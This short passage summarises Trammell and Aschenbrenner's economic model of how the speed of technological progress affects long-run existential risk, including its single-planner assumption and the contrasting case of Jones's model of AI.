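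Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and is sooner rich enough to buy safety. In their illustration, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This result assumes that danger comes from living with a given level of technology. If it comes from developing new technology, as in Jones's model of AI, they find that speeding up can raise or lower the risk. Their model has a single planner who sets safety policy for everyone, which leaves out competing countries and companies that have reasons to let others pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough.
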